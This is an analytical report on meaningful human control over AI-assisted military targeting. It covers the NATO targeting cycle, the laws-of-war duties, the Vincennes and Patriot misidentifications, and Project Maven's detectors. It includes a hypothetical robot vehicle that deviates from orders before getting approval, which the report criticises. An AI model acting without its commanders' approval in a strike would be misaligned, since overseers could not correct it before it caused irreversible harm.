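# Meaningful human control over AI-assisted military targeting

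## How targets are chosen, and what human control over the choice requires

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, in a debate about weapons that would pick and attack targets by themselves. The requirement applies equally to the programs armed forces now use to sift intelligence, find and rank possible targets, and recommend strikes. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation, which can make human control look guaranteed.

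A person can approve every strike without having meaningful control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, contains the standard illustration, in which someone presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person approves every strike, yet the same strikes would follow if an engineer wired the light straight to the weapon. What control requires beyond pressing the button depends on what an approval is normally based on, so this section starts with how armed forces choose targets when they follow their official procedures.

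### The targeting cycle

Military staff use "targeting" to mean a long decision process, of which the explosion is a small part. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reconstructs NATO's version from alliance doctrine, courses and exercises, and interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The process has six phases, but in practice they overlap and staff often go back a step.

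The North Atlantic Council, the political body in which NATO's member states sit, first decides to intervene, sets the aims and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. In phase one, the joint force commander, the officer who runs the campaign, turns those aims into military objectives, tasks and limits, including limits on civilian harm. Every later target should be traceable to one of these objectives. US Air Force doctrine warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can lose track of the objectives and fall into "blind target servicing".

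People select targets in phase two, target development, which also includes most of the checking. Intelligence analysts study an enemy system as a whole, such as an air-defence network, to find its important parts. This can take months. In vetting, analysts check that the intelligence on a target is accurate and that the place serves the function recorded in its file. In validation, staff ask whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may shoot), what harm to civilians is likely, and what would happen if they left the target alone. The air, land, sea and special-operations commands nominate the validated targets for a joint list. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that the force may not attack.

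A working group reviews the candidate targets several times and passes them to a board. At the board's meeting, the chief targeteer, the director of operations and the legal adviser brief the commander, who approves each target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence.

In phase three, specialists match a weapon to each target and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. They have used software for this since long before current AI. The estimate informs the commander, who must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. In phase four, the commander gives final approval and targets are assigned to units. In phase five, the unit repeats much of the same reasoning in finer detail, then finds, tracks and strikes the target. Phase six is an assessment of what the strike achieved and whether it was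 lawful. Observation from aircraft may miss civilian harm that people on the ground would see, so a reliable assessment can require a visit to the site.

By the time someone releases the weapon, many other people have already made most of the decisions. Intelligence staff do some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work, by Ekelhof's estimate, so the commander on the board judges a briefing that summarises other people's analysis. AI software introduced in phase two changes what goes into that briefing, but the approval in phase four looks the same as before.

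This process, which planners call deliberate targeting, requires time. In dynamic targeting, a target appears at short notice, such as when a mobile rocket launcher leaves its shelter or a wanted person gets into a car. A small team on duty must then identify the target, consult a lawyer, estimate the harm and get a decision before the chance passes, sometimes within minutes. A force acting in self-defence follows no elaborate process. Deliberate targeting can also give way to dynamic targeting during a war. NATO finds it politically awkward to study potential targets in a country it is not fighting, and Ekelhof warns that in a sudden war its forces might exhaust their prepared targets within days or weeks and fall back on reacting to events. A commander in that position might understandably welcome a machine that finds more targets.

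### What the law asks of the people who decide

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the main duties. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the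 target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept the core of these duties as customary law.

These rules are addressed to people. Article 36 (2016), the British campaign group behind the fire-button example, bases its legal argument on this point. (The group shares its name with the same protocol's article on reviewing new weapons.) It argues that a machine never applies the law but only runs a process, such as matching a heat pattern, and that a human commander must anticipate the results when judging whether the attack is lawful. This is an advocate's reading, and the group concedes that existing law does not by itself set a narrow limit on what machines may do, but the reading fits the wording of Article 57 well.

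The protocol does not define how much checking is "feasible". States commonly take the word to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, and a 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons has similar wording. The duty therefore concerns the commander's conduct, and a commander who checked properly but was still wrong has not broken it. Failing to make an easy check may break it, even if the target turns out to be military.

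A database entry is a claim that somebody made on a particular date. If the planner has two days, can see that the entry is eight years old and can order a fresh image, then ordering the image is feasible. If the software hides the date, the planner may not realise that there is anything to verify, and the fault shifts towards whoever built or bought the software. Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and who last checked it, therefore affects legal responsibility.

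Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that accuracy figures describe how often a system is right across many cases and do not predict what it will do in the next one. An officer who relies on a machine's recommendation knowing only that the system is usually right has verified nothing about the particular building. Checking takes time, and may use up the time the machine saved. The paper makes this last point about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than thirty minutes after launch and a false alarm could be catastrophic, so people have to spend some of those minutes confirming what the system detected.

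They also distinguish time shortages that are inherent, as with the missile, from those that superiors create by demanding that reviewers keep pace with the software. This distinction seems important for interpreting the word "feasible". A hurried check may be all that anyone could do when the enemy's actions limit the time, but lack of time is a much weaker excuse when the limit comes from the force's own production target, because the commander could have slowed down.

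### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then formally makes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of the diplomacy has concerned autonomous weapons, but most of the cases in the following sections involve decision-support systems.

People often describe the difference in terms of a loop. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot attack until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx can detect, track and engage incoming missiles in a fully automatic mode. Some aircraft automatically release flares against missiles after the crew flicks a "consent" switch once, at the start of the mission. A decision-support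 system, by definition, has a human in the loop.

Terms like "in the loop" describe a person's place in the targeting process but not how much that person knows about a strike. Article 36's 2013 memorandum discussed sensor-fused artillery shells. A commander fires such a shell at a chosen area, and its sensors pick out a vehicle there by, for example, the heat of its engine. Nobody approves the final target, and a school bus might have a matching heat signature. Still, the commander knows how large the area is, that the search will be short, and perhaps that no civilian traffic is near. An officer who clicks to approve each entry on a long list of machine-generated names or buildings is in the loop for every strike, but may know less about any of them than the commander knows about the shell strike.

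Amoroso and colleagues say this arrangement can be a "procedural façade of control", and argue that the demand for meaningful human control should extend to decision support. One of their reasons is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. They also cite career incentives. An officer who overrides the software and is wrong will take the blame personally, whereas one who follows it can blame the software.

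Ekelhof, however, thinks that such technology could increase human control, because a commander with a better picture of the area makes a better-informed choice. A program that compares every proposed target with the no-strike list, as reliably at night as during the day, gives the approving officer a check that a tired analyst might not. Whether a system labelled "decision support" increases or reduces human control depends on its design and on the conditions in which people work.

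### From a campaign phrase to a set of conditions

In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal provided that the system assessed the legal principles appropriately. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group Article 36 contrasted the two statements and asked the government to explain what "human control" meant. The group noted that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and argued that this alone could hardly be enough to count as human control.

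The group proposed meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have information about the area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The group was writing about robots, but the requirement to know why a target was suggested now reads as if it were written with recommendation software in mind.

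By 2016 the list had grown to four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Article 36 acknowledged that "meaningful" is a placeholder. Using "appropriate" or "sufficient" instead would still require saying what the control consists of. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UN experts have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof compared such formulas and found that the disputes were mostly about minor points.

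What humans are meant to control matters more than the word "meaningful". *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over weapons, over certain functions of weapons or over each attack. The group Article 36 had chosen its words for a legal reason, because the rules on proportionality and precaution apply to each attack. One attack may include several explosions and several objects, but if a single human judgement covers a whole district for a whole week, nobody has weighed the risk to civilians at any particular place and hour. The group feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea of "an attack" in this way, and a commander who approves two hundred recommended targets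 with one signature stretches it just as far.

These definitions list elements without explaining why they belong together. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, tried to supply the reason. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, according to which people are responsible for an action when it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting from a phobia doesn't meet the first condition, and a brainwashed person doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, the software and the weapon together as one way of deciding, and apply the same two conditions to it.

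They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. For the facts they borrow a device from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and let M be the method that a force uses to find out, whatever mixture of sensors, software and analysts it may be. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

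- if P were true, M would indicate that children are present;
- if P were false, M would not indicate it.

The "would" matters because a method can give correct answers for a bad reason. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A target database has the same flaw if it lists a building as a barracks because it was a barracks when somebody last looked. The entry may be correct, but it would be the same if the army had moved out and a clinic had moved in, so it does not track the building's use. Tracking also requires that the finding be able to change what happens. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the strike, then an indication of children must be able to stop it.

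The other condition is tracing. At least one person among those who design, operate or deploy the system must understand what it can do and what its use may cause, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. On this account, nobody has control, even if everyone acts in good faith, when the programmers know the system's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they must answer for it but overestimate what it can do.

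Meaningful human control in this sense does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and uses it anyway because that suits the plan, controls the weapon and is guilty of what follows.

### Four tests

These definitions lead to four questions to ask about any approval of a strike. The questions are this report's working criteria, and no treaty or military manual contains them in this form.

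1. Knowledge: does the person who approves know what the target is, why somebody or something proposed it, how old and how good the evidence is, and in what ways the system tends to go wrong?
2. Time: can that person examine these things for this target before deciding?
3. Power to refuse: can the person reject, delay or ask for more, and does a refusal actually stop the strike, at no unreasonable cost to the one who refuses?
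4. Traceable responsibility: can an investigator afterwards find a person who understood the decision and must answer for it?

The knowledge requirement combines Article 36's demand for information with the understanding that tracing requires. It also covers the group's call for reliable and transparent technology, since an officer cannot know how far to trust a recommendation from a system nobody has tested. The time requirement comes from the element of timely judgement. The power to refuse rests on Article 57's duty to cancel or suspend, and on the half of tracking that concerns reasons, because a system does not respond to a reviewer's reasons if the reviewer's refusal changes nothing. Traceable responsibility combines tracing with the accountability that every version of the definition includes.

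None of the four includes a number, and inventing one would be a mistake. The time a person needs depends on what they still have to find out. Just Security's *Defining meaningful human control* gives the example of a fighter pilot who has meaningful control despite having only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Seconds can be enough when the question is narrow and others have done the rest of the work well, but they are not enough for a reviewer who is the first person to consider whether a house contains a fighter or a family.

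### Is one person's control the right thing to ask for?

Ekelhof is probably the most experienced critic of the approach. If control runs through six phases and dozens of people, a debate about the last person before the weapon has the wrong focus. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice" and concluded that meaningful human control was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* makes a similar argument using an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. The public asks whether the operator had control, but it should also ask about the designers and the planner who allowed the weapon into that area.

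Defenders of the phrase answer that they never meant control by the operator alone. According to an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the earliest version of the idea did not require physical control over a weapon, and later work treated human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. The texts support this reply, since Article 36 wrote in 2016 of a "wider system" and included those who produce and maintain the technology. But the reply concedes Ekelhof's main point about where to look for human control.

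The concession does not make the approval harmless. Mark Roorda, another writer on NATO targeting, had argued that commanders keep enough control over an autonomous weapon if they follow the alliance's targeting procedure before they launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be exercised at the moment of firing, but they object that a procedure can require a commander to understand a system without ensuring that the commander does. The same worry applies when many people share control, because each may reasonably rely on a check that somebody else was supposed to make. If the vetting analyst trusts the software, the lawyer trusts the analyst and the commander trusts the lawyer, all three may sign off without any of them having made the check. It therefore seems best to apply the four tests to each stage on Ekelhof's map, beginning with vetting and validation,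 where a mistake is easiest to catch.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*, which is to give up the word "control". They argue that control and autonomy conflict, and that an army that supervises every action of its machines loses the benefit of their autonomy. They also argue that an enemy will jam the radio link that supervision depends on, and will act faster than a supervisor can. They would extend to machines the practice of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. They take the term "meaningful human command" from an earlier paper by Devitt, but change its meaning. Responsibility would rest on the command structure and its norms, as it does when a lieutenant acts on a captain's intent. They add that talk of a responsibility gap is misleading, because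 a chain of human decisions always precedes the use of such a machine.

This disagreement is partly about words. They define control as direct oversight of a system's actions and the ability to intervene in them, which is much narrower than what Article 36 meant. The substantive disagreement is clearest in their example of a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, the vehicle's request for permission fails to get through, and it goes ahead because the soldier might die if it waits. The commander approves after the detour has begun.

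That behaviour is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a strike, because approval after the fact cannot call back a bomb. The example also involves no choice of target, and the paper grants that the mutual trust among soldiers on which mission command rests does not extend to machines. Its claim that a chain of decisions always exists is true, but does not address the case of the well-informed programmers and the overconfident commanders, where the chain is complete but the understanding is missing. Command also works at the level of the mission, while the duties to verify, to weigh and to call off apply to each attack. An officer deciding whether to strike a recommended target therefore needs to know more than the commander's intent.

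## Two failures before modern AI: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews were among the first in the military to rely on computers for information about their targets, long before those computers used machine learning. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In each case, someone on duty had the authority not to fire. Official investigations of all three shootdowns left an unusually full record of what the equipment displayed and how the crews interpreted it.

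### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that joins a powerful radar to computers that track many aircraft at once and show them as symbols on screens. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to work that out.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighter jets. The Airbus was 27 minutes late on a routine flight to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

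The radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it as unknown and presumably hostile. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, which listed the flight as leaving almost half an hour earlier. He also queried its transponder using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 gave the same civilian code throughout its flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the supervisor saw on a separate indicator a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14.

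Fogarty's explanation is that the indicator was picking up signals from the wrong area. It covered a zone that the operator had to move by hand because it did not follow the selected aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas and then did not move the zone for almost 90 seconds, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The main Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner. Another crew member nevertheless tagged it "F-14" on the large screen, in a text field limited to 24 characters, which left no room to give the basis for the identification.

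Captain Will Rogers told the regional commander that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable live data link, so he could not check the aircraft's identification. Around this time, an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

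Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Then he began to hear reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key when the airliner was about 10 miles away. It was still climbing and inside its assigned air corridor when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

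Several crew members remembered a descent that never took place. Their recollections differ sharply from the tapes:

| Distance from the ship | Crew members' recollections | Aegis tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 miles | Starting to descend | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing |
| 15 miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | Various figures from 6,000 to 10,000 feet | 12,950 feet, climbing |

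Some of the remembered events happened later than they seem to have. Fogarty traced one remembered altitude, 7,800 feet, to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. But the reports that the airliner was descending began before the launch and reached the captain.

The layout of the displays made such a mistake easier. Rogers and his advisers followed the battle on four large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small text read-out at each console, alongside course, speed, range and other data. The read-out did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to read the number, remember it and read it again, in a room where a hard turn at 30 knots was throwing books off the desks. Fogarty thought that one petty officer might have swapped range and altitude, or that listeners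 might have taken his ranges for altitudes. Ranges of 14, 13 and 12 miles could be mistaken for altitudes of 14,000, 13,000 and 12,000 feet.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Aegis gives each aircraft a number, which the crew use to refer to it. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, but its number then changed to 4131. Two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Anyone who asked about 4474 at that point would have been told about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty ruled out one version of this problem, in which two aircraft carry the same number on the data link between ships. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, used his data to reopen the question of whether the change of number contributed. Crew members did remember speeds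 of 445 to 450 knots, when the airliner was flying at about 385. This suggests they may have seen the other aircraft's data, but some of those speeds were reported together with the altitude of 7,800 feet, so they may also date from after the hit.

The crew also expected an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The petty officer who reported the descent was sure he was watching an F-14. He called out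 his warnings whenever there was a gap on the internal circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

### Who or what was to blame

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. He also held Iran partly responsible for the shootdown because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

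Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". He issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on without looking at the read-out in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching the ship and not answering. He recommended dropping the censure, and the defence secretary dropped it. Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when he held fire at 20 miles, and the main changes before the launch were the shorter distance and the reported descent. Even Crowe wanted better displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

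The Vincennes crew's decision to fire is harder to defend because better information was available nearby. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some operators identified the aircraft as a civilian flight, and the captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

The error also persisted after the engagement. When Fogarty's findings appeared, the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor.

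*Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (Dotterway, 1992) looked beyond stress to the ship's organisation and the wider context. Fogarty's own evidence supports that approach. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, took over the vacated console. Crist concluded that this had removed a double check. Iran's government maintains that the United States acted recklessly after provoking Iranian forces, and some analysts blame Rogers's aggressiveness, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

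### Patriot and the Tornado

On the Vincennes, the main computer had the right altitude. In 2003 the computer itself was wrong.

Patriot is a ground-based missile system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had sent Patriot batteries to Iraq and Kuwait to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

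In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software classified objects partly by their flight path, and its criteria, based on the many anti-radiation missiles that exist worldwide, were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent could meet them. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

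Two identification channels had failed separately. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew, and the battery did not have the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The software counted the lack of a reply towards the hostile classification, although it showed only that nothing had answered. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

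The British board of inquiry listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, communications, aircraft routing and both IFF failures among the contributory factors. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command, by contrast, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

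The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. But the board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in earlier exercises, and that batteries could be very much alone on the battlefield. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, but this war involved some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

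That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would raise two false alarms. If it also detected nine real missiles, a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong two times in eleven. The two million and the error rate are illustrative, but Patriot did engage nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

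### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human check. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. The interceptor's own seeker found a Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

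Central Command's account differs. Its summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), stated that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. Each mistaken report reinforced the others. Hawley's version explains what fooled the operators, which the summary did not, but he was writing fourteen years later. In both versions, a precaution meant to give people a second look failed to do so.

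Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. Training improved after 2003, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Control when the display is wrong

The incidents fail the test of knowledge most clearly, because every approving officer was wrong about what was in the sky. The remedy is less clear. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computers alone, whereas the Patriot crews relied on theirs too much, an example of the automation bias that psychologists also study in laboratories. Telling officers to trust the machine less would have helped the Tornado but not Flight 655. Showing them the basis for each label would have been more useful. The "F-14" tag was based on a code that appeared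 briefly on one indicator, and the missile symbol was based on broad criteria and an unanswered query. Later designers have tried to make this kind of information visible.

Time was short in every case, but extra time alone did not help. Rogers gained some by holding fire at 20 miles, but the reports he received in that interval were worse than the earlier ones because nobody used the time to check them.

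Rogers could have refused to fire, as he had already done once. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have refused, though their training pushed them to shoot early. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the tactical director never knowingly decided to fire and so had no chance to refuse.

Responsibility is the hardest to trace. The Vincennes's tapes recorded the button presses of many operators, but not those made at the captain's display. The defence secretary withdrew the only censure in that case. Central Command disciplined nobody for shooting down the F/A-18, although Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director. In the Tornado case, some people had chosen the broad criteria and others had trusted the result. This is close to the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which nobody both understands the system and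 expects to answer for it.

In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. Both aviators survived. This time the investigation faulted the captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported.

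All these crews believed they were defending themselves or forces nearby, and had minutes or less to decide. Waiting can be fatal in that position. Rogers's crew knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the same waters in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. An officer reviewing a planned strike on a building may have hours or weeks, and a refusal usually means a delayed or missed target. Stress and haste therefore excuse much less in planned targeting, and these shootdowns cannot show how often an unhurried reviewer would make the same mistakes. But some of the errors came from Patriot's classification criteria, its crews' training and the layout of the Aegis screens, which were settled well before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

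## Project Maven from 2017 to 2024: from labelling video to supporting strikes

Project Maven, the AI programme that the Pentagon began in 2017, gave American forces software to search for things nobody had noticed yet, whereas the computers on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries tracked aircraft that were already approaching. At first Maven labelled objects in drone video. In early 2024 an official at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told reporters that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes.

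Most public information about the project's inner workings comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who conducted hundreds of interviews for her book *Project Maven* (2026). The Pentagon keeps the budget secret and has for years exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests, so few documents are available to check the participants' memories against. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), praises its neutrality but suggests that Manson may sometimes have been given a curated view.

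### A project to label video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted to turn the Pentagon's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence quickly. The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the war against Islamic State, using algorithms that detected and classified objects and alerted analysts to them. The memo contains nothing about choosing targets. The team reported directly to Work, and its steering group included the Pentagon's lawyers.

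Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, directed the project, while Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day until late 2021. Both presented it as help for overworked analysts. Shanahan told a conference that adding 1,000 more analysts was not realistic or feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Cukor started with 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would "not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

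Cukor and his backers had a larger private ambition. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that they wanted from the outset to target people and objects with the help of AI. Work told Manson that the goal had always been two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy on the move" meant robots and drones at the front. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that "autonomy at rest" meant software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons.

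Cukor's public statement was technically true, since detecting a vehicle is different from deciding to attack it. But labelling video is part of target development, so it affects what later reaches the commander. Cukor, himself an intelligence officer, also wanted to send the output straight to operations staff, bypassing the intelligence branch. This saves time, but intelligence analysts normally vet detections, so without them the operations staff may be the first to check.

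### What a detector does, and how often it was right

Engineers train a computer-vision detector on images in which people have marked and labelled the objects. The detector then marks each area of a new image that resembles a type of object it was trained on, and attaches a label and a score. The engineers choose how high the score must be before a mark appears on the screen. Raising this threshold removes false marks, such as rocks and shadows labelled as vehicles, but also hides more marks on real vehicles. A Department of Defense budget document, which lists $221 million for Maven in 2020, gives "person, vehicle, and weapon" as examples of what the algorithms detect, but none of these labels shows whether a person is a fighter.

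The team installed its first algorithms at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. It chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) quotes Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, calling the country "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. The detector treated every frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked far too much. The special operators soon disconnected it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists at the time reported strong praise from Maven's military users, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

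A specialist who knew the analysts' job then went to work beside them. They tried out details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or with a filled shape, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. But Kraus reports that Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time.

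That figure describes only one of the two things people mean by accuracy:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all the real objects in the video

A reviewer can improve precision by rejecting the detector's false marks, but this does not improve recall. The detector leaves no marks on the objects it misses, so somebody has to watch the rest of the video to find them. A team that assigns fewer people to watch video because it has the software gives up that check.

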